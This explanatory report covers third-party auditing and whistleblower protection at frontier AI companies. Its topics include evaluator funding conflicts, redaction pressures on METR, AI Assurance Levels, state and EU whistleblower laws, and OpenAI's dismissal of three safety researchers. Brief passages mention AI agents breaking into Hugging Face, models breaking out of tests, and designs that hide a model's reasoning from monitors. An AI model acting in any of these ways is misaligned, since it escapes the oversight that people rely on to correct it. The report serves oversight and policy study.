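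Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, so Accenture could lose more than an evaluation fee if a harsh report damaged the relationship. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

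Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all financial relationships and that people moving between AI companies and auditors wait for a cooling-off period. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and new ways of paying for audits. One possibility would be a common fund that every developer pays into and an outside body spends on audits. Developers would then no longer choose their reviewers, and might get ones who understood their systems less well.

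Developers currently choose their outside reviewers. In many cases, OpenAI can even approve the individual members of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones.

### How good relations affect the findings

A reviewer that takes no fee still needs the company to invite it back. METR admits that this affected its pilot. It set "a relatively high bar" for disputing redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also accepted some redactions of interesting details that supported its key claims, and did not mention these redactions individually.

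Wijk and colleagues make a similar admission in their Hugging Face report. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction.

Critics concluded that the investigation was not independent at all, because OpenAI had set the questions, could redact the text, and could decline to invite the same people again. One commenter on the pilot wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Some readers argued that OpenAI had got the publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny, and that no other industry would call such a report independent.

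METR says in both reports that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures. It also regards the engagements as steps towards better ones. The pilot gave it more editorial independence than its earlier evaluations had, and OpenAI shared more data with the Hugging Face researchers whenever they found what they had inadequate. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

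METR's record partly supports this reply. It published the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey and concluded that the company's August report understated how fast its research was accelerating. However, outsiders can't know how many criticisms METR decided not to make, and every judgment call it describes would have made its reports milder. The criticisms in such a report therefore deserve to be taken seriously, since the reviewer made them despite this pressure, but the absence of others is not very reassuring.

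### The Illinois audit

All of these reviews required a company's consent. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, though the two counts may be based on different definitions. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

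Illinois will instead require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which includes keeping the promises in its own safety framework. But a company can comply with a weak framework. If the framework promises a quarterly assessment of internal use but sets no standard for the tests, the company could run poor tests every quarter and still pass.

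The auditor's legal right to unredacted documents gives it a stronger claim to evidence than most voluntary reviewers have. OpenAI, for example, can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. But the auditor can demand other materials only if they are "reasonably necessary" for the audit. A company might argue, for instance, that an auditor who has read its assessment of internal use does not need the logs behind it.

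The developer hires the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to stay on good terms with it. These audits also require several kinds of expertise. An ordinary compliance firm can establish whether a committee met, but it may not know whether a test brought out a model's full ability. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of these skills form consortia or bring in subcontractors. METR has many of the skills, but it could not accept a fee from a developer without changing its policy on funding from companies.

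If the auditor describes its methods and evidence well, as required, readers will be able to tell whether it inspected test logs or only read policies and asked managers whether they had followed them.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much the auditor had to rely on unverified claims from the company.

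| Level | How the auditor works | What it can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Properties of that system, if the company's information is accurate | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in particular systems | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
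| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Firmer conclusions about the whole company, without fully ruling out serious deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods that work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

Suppose a company claims that none of its models broke out of a test last year. An AAL-1 auditor might examine one model's test records and find no break-outs. An AAL-2 auditor could also interview staff, inspect the monitoring and check how the company searched its records, which might catch an honest omission such as the transcripts Anthropic overlooked in July. At AAL-3, the auditor might trace tests through every team's systems. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had deliberately hidden a set of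 runs. Doing so would probably require a record of all the company's computing that the company could not alter.

The Hugging Face investigation was closest to AAL-1, since it covered one incident and used data that OpenAI had supplied. METR's pilot assessed whole companies, as AAL-2 requires, but relied heavily on what those companies told METR. METR's work at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if its access proves as broad in practice as Anthropic has described.

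The levels measure how well an auditor has checked the facts, and they don't set a standard for how safe a company must be. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing also needs meaningful safety standards and strong incentives to comply with them. A thorough AAL-2 audit could establish with little doubt that a company had followed its safety framework, even if that framework was weak.

Higher levels also cost more, and their conclusions can go out of date just as quickly, since a company may change a model or its safeguards a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state the assumptions it depends on, and its findings to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. They suggest repeating deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, while monitoring software continuously and starting a new review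 after a major release or serious incident.

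## Protecting staff who raise concerns with reviewers

Employees usually know better than outside reviewers where to look, however much access the reviewers have. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI on 29 October, which cites The New York Times. The lawmakers complain that OpenAI left the warnings out of its 31 August response to earlier questions from Congress. A reviewer who had only that response would not have known to ask about the warnings.

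Employees tend to raise concerns inside the company first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards for tips about financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the problem internally. All of them eventually went to the SEC, so the figure doesn't measure how often internal channels resolve a concern.

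Staff who report concerns internally also risk retaliation. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites research on retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, more than 90% of which involved people who had reported internally. That may be partly because most people report internally first.

### Legal protections

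California and Illinois have whistleblower rules written for AI companies, though the Illinois rules only take effect in January 2027. Staff in New York rely mainly on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to all employers. The EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| | California | Illinois | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
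| People protected | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Employees, former employees, applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and others |
| Concerns that qualify | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Safety concerns about developing or deploying AI; under the state's general Whistleblower Act, breaches of law and dangers to public safety | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
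| Strength of belief | Reasonable cause; good faith for the internal channel | Good faith, under the general act | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
| Permitted recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | The company's internal process; under the general act, also public agencies and courts | Supervisors and public bodies, normally after trying to tell the employer | The company's internal channel or a public authority; the public only in limited cases |
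| Follow-up | Monthly updates to the employee; quarterly summaries to officers and directors | Monthly updates to the employee; quarterly summaries to directors | None specified | Acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within three months after that |

The whistleblower protections in California's AI law, SB 53, cover few people. An engineer who comes across a danger outside their own job may not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Under the text on the legal website FindLaw, the employee must also have "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken SB 53. An employee with a well-founded fear of an accident that would injure ten people is therefore protected only if they also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act. California's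 general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of law, but a company with a dangerous model may not have broken any law.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law-firm alert, adds that employers must notify staff of their rights in writing every year and have them acknowledge the notice. Monthly updates to the employee make it harder for a company to ignore a report, because the employee will notice if nothing has happened. Quarterly summaries to directors let them ask why a concern is still open, though managers will usually have written the summaries.

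A California employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover attorney's fees. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* notes that individuals cannot sue under the Illinois AI act. An employee there would therefore have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act.

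None of these laws lists a private reviewer such as METR among the recipients. In the EU, telling one might count as a public disclosure, which the directive protects only if the company or an authority has failed to act in time, the danger is imminent or manifest, or going to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. Staff who talk to a reviewer therefore depend mostly on the company's permission and on how clearly the company has defined it.

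### Internal channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has a process for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy:

1. An employee reports a suspected breach, anonymously if they wish. AIWI, describing an earlier version of the process, notes that Anthropic uses a reporting system from NAVEX, an outside company.
2. The report can go to more than one recipient, so an employee with a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer does not have to send it to that officer.
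3. Anthropic investigates and records its finding in writing.
4. The company promptly notifies the board of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help employees who are unsure and do not want to accuse anyone. According to AIWI, the process also seems to be open to outside evaluation organisations, so a reviewer could use it to report a breach.

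But it covers only noncompliance. A researcher who thinks that the policy itself sets a threshold too high has no breach to report.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers far more, including unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards and gaps in testing, but its process for these concerns is weaker than its process for ordinary misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns it to an investigation team, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The policy says this is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline and promises no written finding, though the employee will learn when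 the review has ended.

OpenAI reasons that people can disagree about safety in good faith, and that such a disagreement may not involve any wrongdoing to investigate. But safety concerns and misconduct can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. An employee may not know whether a violation was intentional, and the company's judgment about intent could decide whether anyone formally investigates it.

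AIWI considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer as of January 2026, but found in it no explicit commitment to California's monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or yearly notices, and no way to appeal. OpenAI may do some of this in practice. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for xAI, which said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) survey that it had a policy but kept it private.

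OpenAI's policy protects staff who report to a public authority, and they need not tell the company first. This protection does not cover reports to METR, which is not a public authority. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of "non-approved communication channels" as examples of misconduct.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals.

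Over the summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Such models would be harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them, and Balesni posted a link to it on OpenAI's Slack. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

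Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the investigation, and Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Later that month, its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

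Each of the three describes a different explanation from the company:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details of what he had said or when, and that "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.
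- Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang says the reason she got was repeated access to an executive's email. According to her, she had needed the access for work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and opened a sensitive message by mistake in September. She says she reported this immediately and did not share the contents.

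All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

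### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Outsiders don't know what information each researcher supposedly mishandled, who received it, or which written rule this broke. They also don't know what OpenAI had authorised Balesni to discuss, or whether anyone had told Korbak not to use Signal with an investigator he was supposed to help. If the disappearing messages are gone from every phone, nobody can check what they contained.

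OpenAI's silence fits either account. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sceptical of the company but accepts that an employer can have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its case against former staff. More details were public when OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

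In their letter, the House Democrats asked what Korbak, Balesni and Wang had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but it kept METR on, with a narrower assignment than METR had proposed.

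California's whistleblower rules might protect what the three dismissed staff members told managers about the dangers of unmonitorable models, if they had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. The rules would not protect a conversation with METR or Greenblatt, so a court would have to determine which conversations led to the dismissals. The public record doesn't show this.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make reviews less informative. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang worries that staff will not tell auditors "what's really going on". Both are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published independent evidence of the effect. But an employee who has heard only that three people lost their jobs after contact with outsiders, or after opening an email, can't tell which conduct to avoid, so the safest course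 is to say little.

### Written rules for talking to reviewers

In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic published part of such a rule two weeks after the dismissals. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages staff to share information with the embedded METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, except for a few off-limits categories. Anthropic says it will generally try to share even model architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

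For a review of the invented Model K, the company could send its staff a note like this:

> From 2 November 2026 to 26 February 2027, you may discuss Model K's tests, logs, incidents and safeguards with the four reviewers named below. You do not need permission, and your manager will not ask what you said. Use the review's message channel, which keeps a copy only the reviewers can open. Do not share customer data, legal advice or the model's architecture. If a reviewer needs any of these, ask the head of security, who will answer you both in writing within two working days. If you share any of them by mistake, tell the head of security within a day, and we will not discipline you.

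The note names people because an organisation's name can be ambiguous. Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research, then helped METR as a contractor, and has since joined METR's staff. An employee allowed to "talk to METR" could reasonably have wondered whether that included Greenblatt, and on which subjects. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, so staff there also need to know who is on that team.

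An approved channel for contacting reviewers would prevent arguments over which messaging apps staff use. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. They limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone, but they also destroy evidence that could clear an employee. Having reviewers keep a copy would preserve that evidence without letting managers read the conversation, although the company would have to trust the reviewers to store it securely.

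The head of security answers the employee and the reviewer in writing, so the employee has proof of permission and the reviewer can report a refusal. The head of security will probably refuse too often, because they are responsible for leaks but not for missed dangers. The company could let a board committee hear appeals.

If the company believes an employee has broken the rules, it should put the allegation in writing before deciding on a penalty. The record should state what information was disclosed, when, to whom and which rule this allegedly broke, and include the employee's full reply. Someone outside the employee's management chain should make the decision, and the company should preserve the messages and tell the reviewer that the employee is no longer its contact. The file can stay confidential, and an auditor, a court or a congressional committee can still use it later to check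 the company's reasons. Korbak says he received nothing in writing, so the dispute rests on his recollection against the company's.

Even with such a file, outsiders may be unable to tell why a company dismissed someone. An employee may have broken a real rule but lost their job mainly for criticising the company. Evidence that the company was more lenient with less outspoken staff who broke similar rules would help, but probably only the company has it. An employee could also use a permitted conversation to leak secrets. A promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding if it appears only in an internal policy. AIWI warns that US employment contracts usually let a company dismiss staff at will, and that this can override such a promise.

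Written rules also don't resolve the conflict when the secret is itself the safety concern. The three researchers were worried about model architectures that would hide a model's reasoning. Architecture is among the secrets OpenAI guards most closely, and Anthropic withholds it from METR by default because of the risk of leaks. An employee who believes a new architecture is dangerous could therefore be unable to explain the danger to a reviewer without breaking the rules, unless the company grants an exception. In California, a covered employee with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe could take the details to the Attorney General, whose staff may need an expert like METR to understand them.
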